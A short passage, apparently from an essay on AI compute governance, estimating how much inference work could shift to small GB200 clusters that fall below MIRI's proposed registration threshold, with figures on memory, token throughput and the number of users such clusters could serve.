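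The 2 billion falls to about 50 million if requests are long, and smaller owners may have received fewer Blackwells than their overall share suggests. Even so, if a limit on inference applied only to the largest providers, a great deal of work could still move elsewhere. How much would move depends on prices and on whether customers would accept an open model, and capacity figures don't measure either.

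Some of that work could run on clusters below MIRI's threshold. Six GB200s equal about 15 H100e, so they would not have to appear in the register. Together they have about 1,100 GB of memory, enough to hold Kimi K2.6's weights and leave room for users' requests. At the same output per chip as a full rack, they would produce about 33,000 tokens per second. If demand were perfectly even, that would give nearly 290,000 people ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day. A small cluster would be less efficient than a full rack, but at a quarter of that output it could serve about 70,000 people.
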